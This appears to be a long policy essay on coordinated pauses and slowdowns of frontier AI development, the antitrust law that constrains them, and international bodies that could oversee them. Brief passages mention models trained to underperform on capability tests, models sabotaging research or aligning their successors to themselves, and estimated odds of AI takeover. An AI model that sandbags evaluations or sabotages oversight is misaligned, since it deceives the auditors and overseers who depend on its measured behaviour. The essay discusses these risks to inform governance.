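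On September 3, 2026, state legislators urged the laboratories to make a much larger agreement, though most of its terms are still open. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) calls it a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, or MAP Framework. The five signers were Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York, Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois, and Scott Wiener of California. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) named only Bores, Didech and Wiener, who wrote their states' laws on frontier AI.

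Bores and the other legislators want the laboratories to negotiate the framework jointly, have third parties verify it, and cooperate until progress on alignment and safety has demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. This last demand is close to a condition for resuming, but they give no way to compare the two rates. They also do not name an activity to limit or an event that would trigger the limit.

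### Coordinated pausing

The most complete design for a pause dates from 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that a failed safety test should stop work at every frontier developer, including those whose own models passed. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as designing biological weapons, finding software vulnerabilities or manipulating people.
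2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops building and deploying similar models, restricts access to similar ones it has already released, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, investigates why it failed, and tries to make it safer. It also prepares controls, such as releasing the model in stages.
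5. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

Much depends on how "similar" is defined, which Alaga and Schuett leave for later research. They mention architecture, size, training data and compute as possible criteria. Under a narrow definition, a rival could keep training a model that has the same dangerous ability but a different design. A broad definition would let one failure stop the whole field, so developers would press for a very high threshold for pausing. The threshold is already hard to set, because pauses are too disruptive to trigger often but a missed danger could be catastrophic.

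The second step also rules out publishing the weights of frontier models, because a developer cannot restrict access to something that anyone can download. Alaga and Schuett are less certain whether developers should stop related research or only stop publishing it. If the research continues in private, a developer could come out of the pause with much better methods.

They cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that a laboratory should pause development if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This is good support for the second step but weaker support for the third, in which companies stop because of another developer's model.

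### Four versions, and what happens if one developer declines

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to carry out the scheme. They differ mainly in who can make a developer stop, and one company's refusal weakens each in a different way.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Who decides when to resume | If one developer declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure after developers publish their test results | Each developer | It publishes nothing, so the public has less to react to, and it gains ground while the others wait |
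| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The developers together | It owes no penalty, and the others may refuse to sign without it |
| Mutual auditor | An auditor that tests every participant's models | The auditor | The auditor never tests its models, so a danger there triggers no pause |
| Legal requirement | A regulator with powers to investigate and fine | The regulator | It cannot refuse within the country, but it can lobby for weaker rules or work abroad |

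Alaga and Schuett concede that, in the voluntary version, one developer outside the scheme might be enough to cause severe harm. They prefer any of the other three versions.

A contract is stronger, but a signatory can still break it and pay the penalty if that is less than the revenue it would lose by pausing. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue to prevent this. A contract between rivals also carries the most antitrust risk, because authorities could treat a pacing agreement as a pact to restrict output, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains. In one variation, each company would sign separately with an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, which could make pausing a condition of membership.

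Alaga and Schuett think the mutual auditor is the best option for companies to adopt soon. One organization would apply the same tests and thresholds to every developer, and none would have to discuss its plans with a rival. In 2023 they thought only ARC Evals, now called METR, could do the job. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it cannot order a pause at either. Developers may be reluctant to give it that power, since a single judgment could cost them billions of dollars.

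Whoever has the power to trigger a slowdown can misuse it. A company in the lead might falsely report a danger to hold back its competitors, and one that is behind might want a pause so it can catch up. If each developer hires its own auditor, the participants avoid depending on one organization, but they have to agree on what counts as failure across different tests.

In the long run, Alaga and Schuett want the law to require pauses. Only this version gives a democratically legitimate body a say in the decision, but it is the slowest to set up, and governments may not enforce the law after passing it.

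### What the parties could limit

A pause is the simplest limit because it stops nearly everything. A longer slowdown has to let some work continue, and each possible limit has a different gap in what it covers.

| Limit on | What it slows | What it misses | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Ever larger training runs | Better methods that need less compute | Have an outside company or undeclared data center do part of the work |
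| Compute for experiments | The search for better methods | Ideas that need little computing | Label capability research as safety research |
| AI-driven research | The feedback from each model to the next | Research by people | Describe the model's work as monitoring or routine coding |
| Internal use | The advantage of keeping the best model in-house | Training, and research with released models | Release the model to a few customers, then use it freely |
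| Release | Public access and misuse | Everything inside the company | Give "partners" access |
| Measured capability | Progress by any route, if the measure captures it | Abilities outside the measure | Train the model to underperform on the test |

Training compute is the easiest of these to count, but a fixed cap weakens over time. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every year, a developer will get eight times as much out of the same cap after three years. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds for this part of his November plan. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and developers could not train or deploy a model above them without corresponding improvements in safety. He does not propose specific thresholds.

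He also wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help to improve the next one, with an exception for safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that Anthropic's own waiting period is much shorter, at 14 days. Häggström considers 14 days absurdly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that there are six more generations of Claude between the takeoff of recursive self-improvement and the critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to between 12 and 18 months. These totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

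Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, until January. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule and that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as capability work and what counts as safety work. These objections are fair, and they would matter more in an agreement among rivals, who would need to know the original start date and agree on a definition of safety work.

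### The AI Futures Project's four regimes

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, goes into much more detail. It sets out four regimes for the US government to enforce, though the group thinks agreements between companies might be enough for some of them. The government would start with the simplest regime and move toward those that are better but harder to run, using either the second or the third but not both. The group spent less than a week on the proposals and calls them tentative.

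The first regime is a temporary pause. Companies could use their compute only for external inference, or running finished models for customers. They would keep earning money but could not train anything, and any spare chips would sit idle. The group sees two main gaps. A company could generate a large amount of training data before the pause and save it for later, and its staff could still find ways to run models more efficiently.

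The second regime would let some research continue. At least 70% of a company's compute would go to outside customers, at least 25% to transparent safety research, and the remaining 5% or so to improving capabilities. A company could try to get around these limits by having a customer generate training data and send it back, so it would also have to promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check how it used its compute.

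The safety share requires telling safety research from capability research, and the two often overlap. For example, Alaga and Schuett note that training a model on human feedback makes it both safer and more useful. The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code. A company that did capability research with this compute would use up its own compute and share the benefits with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. The group therefore suggests starting at about 5%, which would do little harm even if companies misused all of it, and raising the share once the rules work. It assumes that even at 25%, the published safety work would advance capabilities about as much as spending another 5% of compute on them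 directly.

The third regime restricts which models can do the research. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Suppose capability rises 15 points a year on some index. The newest permitted model would then be about 11 points behind the frontier. If recursive self-improvement raised the rate to 60 points a year, the gap would grow to 45 points. The rule therefore has little effect unless progress is fast, so people who doubt that self-improvement will take off have less reason to oppose it. The public would also have access to a model before the company used it for research, and the rule would delay when a model could sabotage that research or align its successor to itself. Auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, which the group considers feasible after some trial and error.

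The fourth regime limits risk directly. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate how much existential risk a company's plans would create over a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. As an example, the group suggests a maximum of about 1% per company per month. Safer companies could move faster, and a company that caught its model misbehaving would have a reason to withdraw it. Companies would also have a reason to agree with each other to use safer methods, even ones ten times less efficient.

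The 1% comes from an example in which AI takes 1.5 years at full speed to get from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at nearly all cognitive work. The group supposes a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed, and about 40% if the regime slows companies as much as possible while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each run an independent 1% risk every month, the total reaches 40% after about 17 months. But a slowdown would lengthen the period, and over two and a half years the total would reach about 60%. Keeping it to 40% would require a monthly limit of about 0.6% per company, and a longer slowdown would require a still stricter one. The group acknowledges that even 1% is an enormous risk, and contrasts it with the US aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours.

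The AI Futures Project considers a good version of this regime ideal but seriously doubts whether anyone could run it well. The regime needs competent assessors who can quantify risks that nobody has measured, and companies would press them for low estimates. A hostile government could use their judgments to punish a company it disliked, which is harder with a compute limit that applies equally to everyone. Companies might also neglect long-term alignment research, since they would mainly try to reduce next month's risk. If companies adopted such a limit voluntarily, one defection could send them all back to racing.

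Compute shares are easier to check, but they slow progress at the wrong time. According to the group, keeping the share constant adds most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak. Extra time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and models can help more with safety research.

### A cap on growth

Capability is closer than compute to what the parties care about. In the simplest case, an index of capability stands at 150 and rises 15 points a year, and the parties agree to limit the rise to 7.5 points a year. The index then reaches 165 after two years instead of one.

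This works only if the index includes unreleased models. Suppose that when a developer signs the agreement, its best public model scores 150 and a model only its staff can use scores 157.5. If the agreement counts only public models, the developer can keep improving its internal ones at the old rate.

| | At signing | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best public model | 150 | 157.5 | 165 |
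| Best internal model | 157.5 | 172.5 | 187.5 |

The developer has kept to the agreement, but its lead over what the public can see has tripled from 7.5 to 22.5 points. Counting internal models closes this loophole but creates a dispute over the baseline. A developer that hides its better model at signing gets a baseline of 150 instead of 157.5, which gives it a full year's growth that the agreement doesn't count.

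Disagreements over measurement also matter more under a cap. If two honest evaluators can differ by 3 points, that difference is a fifth of a normal year's progress but two fifths of what the cap allows in a year. Over three months, the cap allows a gain of less than 2 points, which is smaller than the error. The parties could measure over a longer period, but then a developer could break the agreement for months before anyone was sure.

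Progress also comes in jumps. A developer may not know how capable a model will be until it has trained it. If a training run produces a gain of 10 points, the developer has used up 16 months of allowed growth at once, even if it meant to comply. The agreement would have to specify whether the developer must leave the model unused, may use it only for safety research, or must pay a penalty.

The AI Futures Project suggests using a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, but giving more weight to dangerous skills such as automating AI research. It recommends private tests to make cheating harder. It also thinks auditors could probably detect a model that underperforms on purpose. They would fine-tune the model on research tasks and have AI systems search the company's records for signs that it was trained to underperform. Even an accurate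 score may soon be out of date, because developers often change their models after testing. Alaga and Schuett point out that OpenAI deployed a different version of GPT-4 from the one outside auditors tested.

### Later jumps, laggards and delayed benefits

Slowing down could lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the limits end. If a developer's supply of chips doubles every year during a two-year pause, the developer resumes with four times as much computing power. Alaga and Schuett warn that methods developed on small models during the pause could add to the jump, so they argue that a pause should slow research as well as deployment. The AI Futures Project's inference requirement keeps the chips in use, but a company could still move them to training on the day the agreement ended. A better answer is to raise the limits gradually, for example by following a pause with a cap on growth.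 The AI Futures Project worries most about this build-up of computing power, or "dry tinder", in long international agreements, for which it has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction". It thinks the build-up matters less in a short domestic slowdown.

The objection that laggards will catch up has become stronger since 2023. Alaga and Schuett thought it was overblown, partly because they expected pauses to be short and partly because they believed Chinese companies had little incentive to build frontier language models. The second reason is much less convincing now. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at about four to eight months, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei thinks it is rarely more than six to twelve.

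The group replies that Chinese developers depend partly on American progress, because they train on the outputs of US models and use methods discovered in the United States. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Slower American development would also leave less to steal while companies improved their security. These arguments reasonably support a slowdown of up to a year, but not the much longer one that Lifland (2026) considers necessary in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Writing for the same group in December, he argues that making the risk very small would take many years and therefore probably require an international agreement. In August, the group's members had disagreed about whether to start slowing aggressively right away. By December, Lifland wrote that they favored pausing AI research as soon as possible,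 partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resuming only if negotiations failed.

Delay would also hurt people who would benefit from better AI. Amodei believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and some patients cannot wait longer. Under the growth cap above, the delay grows over time, and after four years the parties would be two years behind where they would otherwise have been. A well-designed limit can reduce this harm. Customers could keep using existing models under all four of the AI Futures regimes, and the risk-based one would let companies build better models whenever they could show that doing so was safe. Some harm would remain, and whether it is worth accepting depends mainly on the size of the danger. A delay of a year or two would be easy to justify if it really cut the chance of a takeover from 75% to 40%, but very hard to justify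 for someone who puts the original risk at 1%.

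## When antitrust law forbids rivals to agree

Any slowdown makes customers wait longer for better AI. A developer may slow down on its own, but rivals who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. The law is based on the idea that competition brings people better and cheaper products sooner, so a pact to release better models later resembles a pact to sell fewer cars. Good motives are a weak defense. In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, and only then at the reasons for it.

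### How American and European law judge agreements

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Almost every contract restrains somebody, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has applied it only to unreasonable restraints. Courts mostly use one of two tests to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without examining their purpose or effects. Agreements between rivals to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers fall into this group because they nearly always harm buyers. Once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement exists, the defendants cannot argue that it was reasonable.

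Courts examine other agreements more fully, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market. The defendants can then show that it also helps competition, for example by creating a product that none of them could offer alone. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would bring the same benefit. Courts also apply this test to ancillary restraints, which are restrictions that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs.

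A joint pause could fall under either test. Customers would argue that it simply limits output, while developers would argue that their joint safety work requires it. Under the per se rule, the developers would almost certainly lose, and the Justice Department could bring criminal charges. Private plaintiffs who win under either test collect three times their loss. In a hypothetical case, 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a one-year pause made the service worth 5% less. The subscribers have lost $240 million, so the developers owe them $720 million, and the subscribers can collect the full amount from any one developer.

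In Europe, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition in the EU. It expressly covers agreements to limit production, technical development or investment, which is a fair description of a pact to slow AI research. But it also has a written exemption for agreements that meet four conditions:

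1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction is indispensable to that benefit.
4. The parties cannot use it to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

Companies must judge for themselves whether they qualify, and they can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they are wrong. The exemption can cover an agreement to withdraw products. In 1999 the European Commission allowed manufacturers that accounted for nearly all European washing machine sales to agree to stop making and importing their least efficient models, because this would save energy and reduce pollution. A common release standard for AI would be rather similar. A pause would be harder to justify under the third condition, because the developers would have to show that no milder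 restriction would work.

Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & antitrust*, examined 14 forms of cooperation between AI developers under EU law, including some meant for a time when AI is more advanced. These range from redistributing "windfall" profits to helping a competitor in order to calm a race, an idea similar to the promise in OpenAI's Charter. They conclude that several of the 14 could infringe Article 101. Safety cooperation is not illegal in general, but the details of each agreement matter.

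### A safety defense that failed

The main American precedent against a safety defense is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society's code of ethics prohibited its members, about 69,000 engineers, from competing on price. An engineer could not discuss a fee until the client had chosen him, and if they failed to agree, the client had to start again with another engineer. The Justice Department sued in 1972.

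The Society admitted that it had the rule but argued that the rule protected the public. It said that if engineers had to bid against each other, the cheapest would win and then do inferior work, making buildings and bridges dangerous. The trial judge made no findings on whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that he did not need to. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that under the rule of reason, courts ask how an agreement affects competition. They cannot ask whether competition is good or bad, because Congress had already answered that question. He wrote that a general exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

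This ruling is a problem for developers who say that racing makes them careless. In September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the subscribers' argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the 1978 case arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing competitive harm against safety at all.

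However, Stevens noted that courts had upheld restrictions related to product safety when they had no anticompetitive effect and were ancillary to a seller's main purpose of protecting the public. The engineers' rule banned price competition in the hope that safety would follow, but it set no requirements for designing a safe bridge. Developers who agree on a test for dangerous capabilities can show a much more direct link between their rule and the danger, whereas a blanket pause looks more like the engineers' ban.

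David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offers a defense that fits antitrust doctrine better. According to Clubic, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. Because this defense treats safety as a benefit to competition, a court would not have to decide whether competition is bad. The defense is weakest on evidence, since a court would want to know how likely the catastrophe is and whether a less restrictive agreement would prevent it.

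### Carmakers who agreed not to get ahead

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four main US carmakers, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back pollution-control technology. According to the government, they had agreed that no company would install a new device before the others, which left none of them with a reason to be first. They had also agreed in 1955 to share patents on pollution devices without royalties, which made their cooperation look public-spirited.

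In 1964 the carmakers told California that they could not equip cars with exhaust controls before the 1967 models. The state then approved four devices from outside suppliers, and the carmakers found that they could equip the 1966 models. The companies settled the case before trial, later in 1969, without admitting wrongdoing. They promised not to restrain competition over such devices and opened their patents to others. Because a settlement creates no precedent, the case is better evidence of what enforcers will challenge than of what the law forbids.

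The carmakers allegedly held back a safety technology, while AI developers would hold back capability to give safety research more time. This difference favors the AI developers, but in both cases the rivals promise that none will go ahead until all do. A common safety standard can also become a maximum. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on reducing emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers can avoid this by making any standard a minimum, leaving each company free to test more thoroughly and offer better safeguards.

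### Which AI agreements are riskiest

No court has ruled on any of the agreements below, so the ratings are estimates from the doctrine and the cases.

| Agreement | Legal risk | What raises it | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Low | Release plans, costs or unreleased capabilities in the reports | Technical details only |
| Common tests | Low to moderate | Tests that favor the companies that wrote them | Independent experts and a process open to small developers |
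| Common release standards | Moderate to high | A shared release date, or a boycott of companies that refuse | A minimum standard for a specific danger, with each company choosing its own date |
| Joint pause | High | No specific danger and no fixed end | A failed test as the trigger, a short duration and an outside decision-maker |
| Cap on training | Highest | Quotas that preserve each company's position | A government that sets and enforces the cap |

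Sharing incident reports has the firmest official support. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that their statement covers technical information such as threat signatures and defensive measures. The statement does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate on the pace of development, capabilities or the timing of releases.

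Tests carry more risk because a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it, as *The “Safety” Cartel* (aicentral) points out. Rivals have abused safety standards in this way before. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited 230 new members to a fire safety association to vote against approving plastic conduit, and the proposal lost by four votes. The Supreme Court let the verdict against Allied Tube, one of the steel conduit makers, stand.

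Using an outside auditor reduces direct contact between rivals but can still create antitrust risk. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a suit against Atlantic City casino hotels that allegedly fixed room rates through shared software. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the court relied on the allegation that the hotels knew their competitors were also supplying nonpublic data. An evaluator who told each developer how capable its rivals' unreleased models were might expose the developers to a similar claim. The law is unsettled, since the appeals court that covers California rejected a comparable case about Las Vegas hotels in 2025.

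### Routes to permission

The least demanding route is a business review letter. A company describes its plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. In 2000 the department cleared an electricity research institute's plan for exchanging cybersecurity information, and later relied on that letter for the 2014 statement. A favorable letter is reassuring, but the department can change its mind, and customers and state attorneys general can still sue.

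The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. If the parties notify the agencies, it also limits damages to the actual loss, which would be $240 million instead of $720 million in the example above. A 2004 amendment extended this protection to standards bodies, but not to the companies that take part in them. The Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, supports protecting cooperation on early research, because firms cannot capture all the benefits of such research, as long as the cooperation does not unnecessarily restrict later competition. A joint safety laboratory fits this description well, but a pause does not, because the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research. This helps explain why Holland & Knight consider the protection only partial.

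Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defense against federal and state antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement made under it. Officials can bring companies together to write one if the president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or preparedness. Officials supervise the meetings, and the attorney general, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would serve the purpose. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used such an agreement to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Cyberattacks by AI agents could plausibly count as a threat to national defense, but the government has mainly used these agreements to secure supplies, so using one to slow production would be new.

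Congress could also create an exemption. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow one that would let AI companies share information on loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* relays a Bloomberg report that the proposal had become part of the annual defense bill. Lawmakers were still negotiating that bill at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). As reported, the proposal covers information sharing, which is already the safest kind of cooperation, and would not authorize a pause.

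A government mandate avoids the problem, because developers who obey a law have not made an agreement with one another. They can also lobby for the law together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961. Informal encouragement from the government is not enough. In 1940 the Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that claimed federal officials had known about and accepted their scheme to support gasoline prices. The White House accord has no legal force, so it is unlikely to protect developers if they discuss the pace of development at their regular meetings on standards.

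### The requests and the official replies

American companies have had little guidance on this. According to aicentral, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into replacements in February 2026. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the update to the guidelines, which dated from 2000, as still in progress. In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the antitrust division, said in April that he was open to "creative solutions" but would crack down on unlawful collaboration.

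In September Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion and left AI policy to the president.

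Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general who oversees the antitrust division, was more welcoming two days later. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he said the administration was considering updating the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He added that any frontier laboratory that wanted a meeting would get one, but that none had asked. By October 7, Koenig (2026) was reporting in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go well beyond the safety conversations that Amodei had mentioned.

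The subscribers filed their proposed class action the day after Woodward spoke. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they accept each company's right to slow down by itself and object only to the companies doing so together. Their evidence of an agreement includes the July employee statement and the other executives' public support for Amodei's essay. This may not be enough to prove an agreement, because companies can share an opinion without promising each other anything.

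The subscribers would also have to show harm. In a separate case, Legal 500 reports, a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's default search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers offered no evidence that better search options would have existed without the agreements. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November the judge in the AI case refused to separate the claims against SpaceXAI from the others. That ruling was procedural, and whether anyone broke the law remains undecided.

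### An excuse, or cover for a cartel?

Many specialists think the companies exaggerate the legal risk. Mondaq quotes Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under Joe Biden, as saying that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don’t prohibit that kind of work". Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier companies have more room for collective safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. OpenAI's Lehane said in September that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not need a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

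These assurances are convincing for incident reports and common tests but give little support for a pause. Asianet Newsable notes that Lehane's talks appear to concern safety, not a broader agreement to slow development. Kanter said that AI companies do not need to coordinate to deliver safe products, so he was not endorsing a joint slowdown. Even a small risk of liability can discourage lawful work when the damages are so large. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, argues that fear of investigation deters safety cooperation that could significantly reduce catastrophic risks.

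Other critics expect an exemption to protect a cartel. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly and using safety as a pretext. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, argues that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Their concern is reasonable, since the steel conduit makers used a safety association to exclude a competitor. It applies mainly to an exemption that lets leading companies decide when others may train or release models. Permission to exchange warnings about dangerous behavior would give the leading companies far less power.

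Most of the experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel rejected a formal antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. Officials can revise guidance more easily than a statute as the technology changes. Guidance would probably be enough for developers who want to share reports and tests. Developers who want to agree on a pause or a cap on training would be much safer with a government order or an agreement under the Defense Production Act. Neither would exempt them from the EU's Article 101, so a pact that the U.S. government had approved could still be illegal in Europe.

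## International bodies that could set standards, inspect or build AI

A US government order could protect American developers from American antitrust law, but it would not bind a laboratory in another country. To cover several countries, governments would need a common body to write the rules, check that developers follow them, or do the riskiest work itself. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe four models:

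- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to agree on what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative, run by governments and companies together, would buy or develop advanced systems and give more countries access to them.
- An AI Safety Project would gather leading researchers and give them computing power and models to study.

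Three of the paper's eleven writers worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. None of the four bodies would exist mainly to slow AI down, although the Governance Organization might later monitor an agreement to do so.

The table sorts the options by what each body would do. Its funding column shows how the existing organization closest to each option pays for its work. These organizations are the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the IAEA, and CERN, the European physics laboratory.

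| Task | Likely members | Powers | Funding of the closest precedent | Why anyone would comply | Place for companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Nearly all states, with independent experts | Publish assessments | IPCC: voluntary contributions from governments | There is nothing to comply with | Supply data and expertise |
| Set and certify standards | All states, or a club of those with frontier developers | Write standards and audit how states apply them | ICAO: dues from member states | Access to markets, chips or models | Help to write the standards, then follow national rules that adopt them |
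| Inspect | States that accept inspection | Visit data centers and report breaches | IAEA: dues and voluntary contributions | Loss of chips, or sanctions by other states | Open their sites and records |
| Build | A small group of states | Run a laboratory | CERN: contributions that reflect national income | Access to the results | Partners, suppliers, or rivals that the laboratory replaces |

### Agreeing on the facts

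The IPCC assesses research on climate change without telling governments which policies to adopt. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote one recent assessment, which drew on 14,000 papers. Governments review the key documents line by line, but any change must be consistent with the scientists' underlying report. A commission on AI would have much less research to assess and no mature discipline to protect it from political pressure. Broad membership would make it more legitimate, but could prevent it from agreeing on anything useful. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest that smaller, less formal panels might keep up better with the technology.

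The United Nations has since chosen a broad body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 experts, who come from every region. In the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, António Guterres calls the panel's mandate intentionally broad, ranging from frontier systems to AI's effects on whole economies. The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on July 1. Its first full assessment is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*.

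The preliminary report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's main concern is that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said there is currently no scientific guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

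The panel can say such things to every government at once, but it cannot make a company share data or a state adopt a rule. Its role is scientific, not regulatory, as Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* points out. Governments discussed the findings in Geneva on July 6 and 7 at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that cannot make law either. By November, new co-chairs were preparing a second Dialogue, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urges them to organize it around the panel's work.

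Assessments alone could still affect the race, since the choices of the two states in Roussel and colleagues' model depend on how much harm they expect from losing control of AI. If both trusted an assessment that raised their estimates, they might want a pause that neither wanted before. An assessment could also lower their estimates, and it won't change them if the states think politics shaped it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a fragile balance: governments want assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones.

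### Common tests without the power to fail anyone

International standards for testing AI are being developed, but slowly. Singapore has proposed one for generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, to a joint committee of the two main international bodies for technical standards. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that more than 35 national bodies, including those of the United States and China, and over 250 experts attended the April meeting that considered it. Such standards usually take several years to complete, and companies are free to ignore them unless a law or contract requires compliance. Ho and colleagues warn that a frontier model can become outdated and widely available within a year, so a standard for a particular kind of model could be obsolete by the time it is published.

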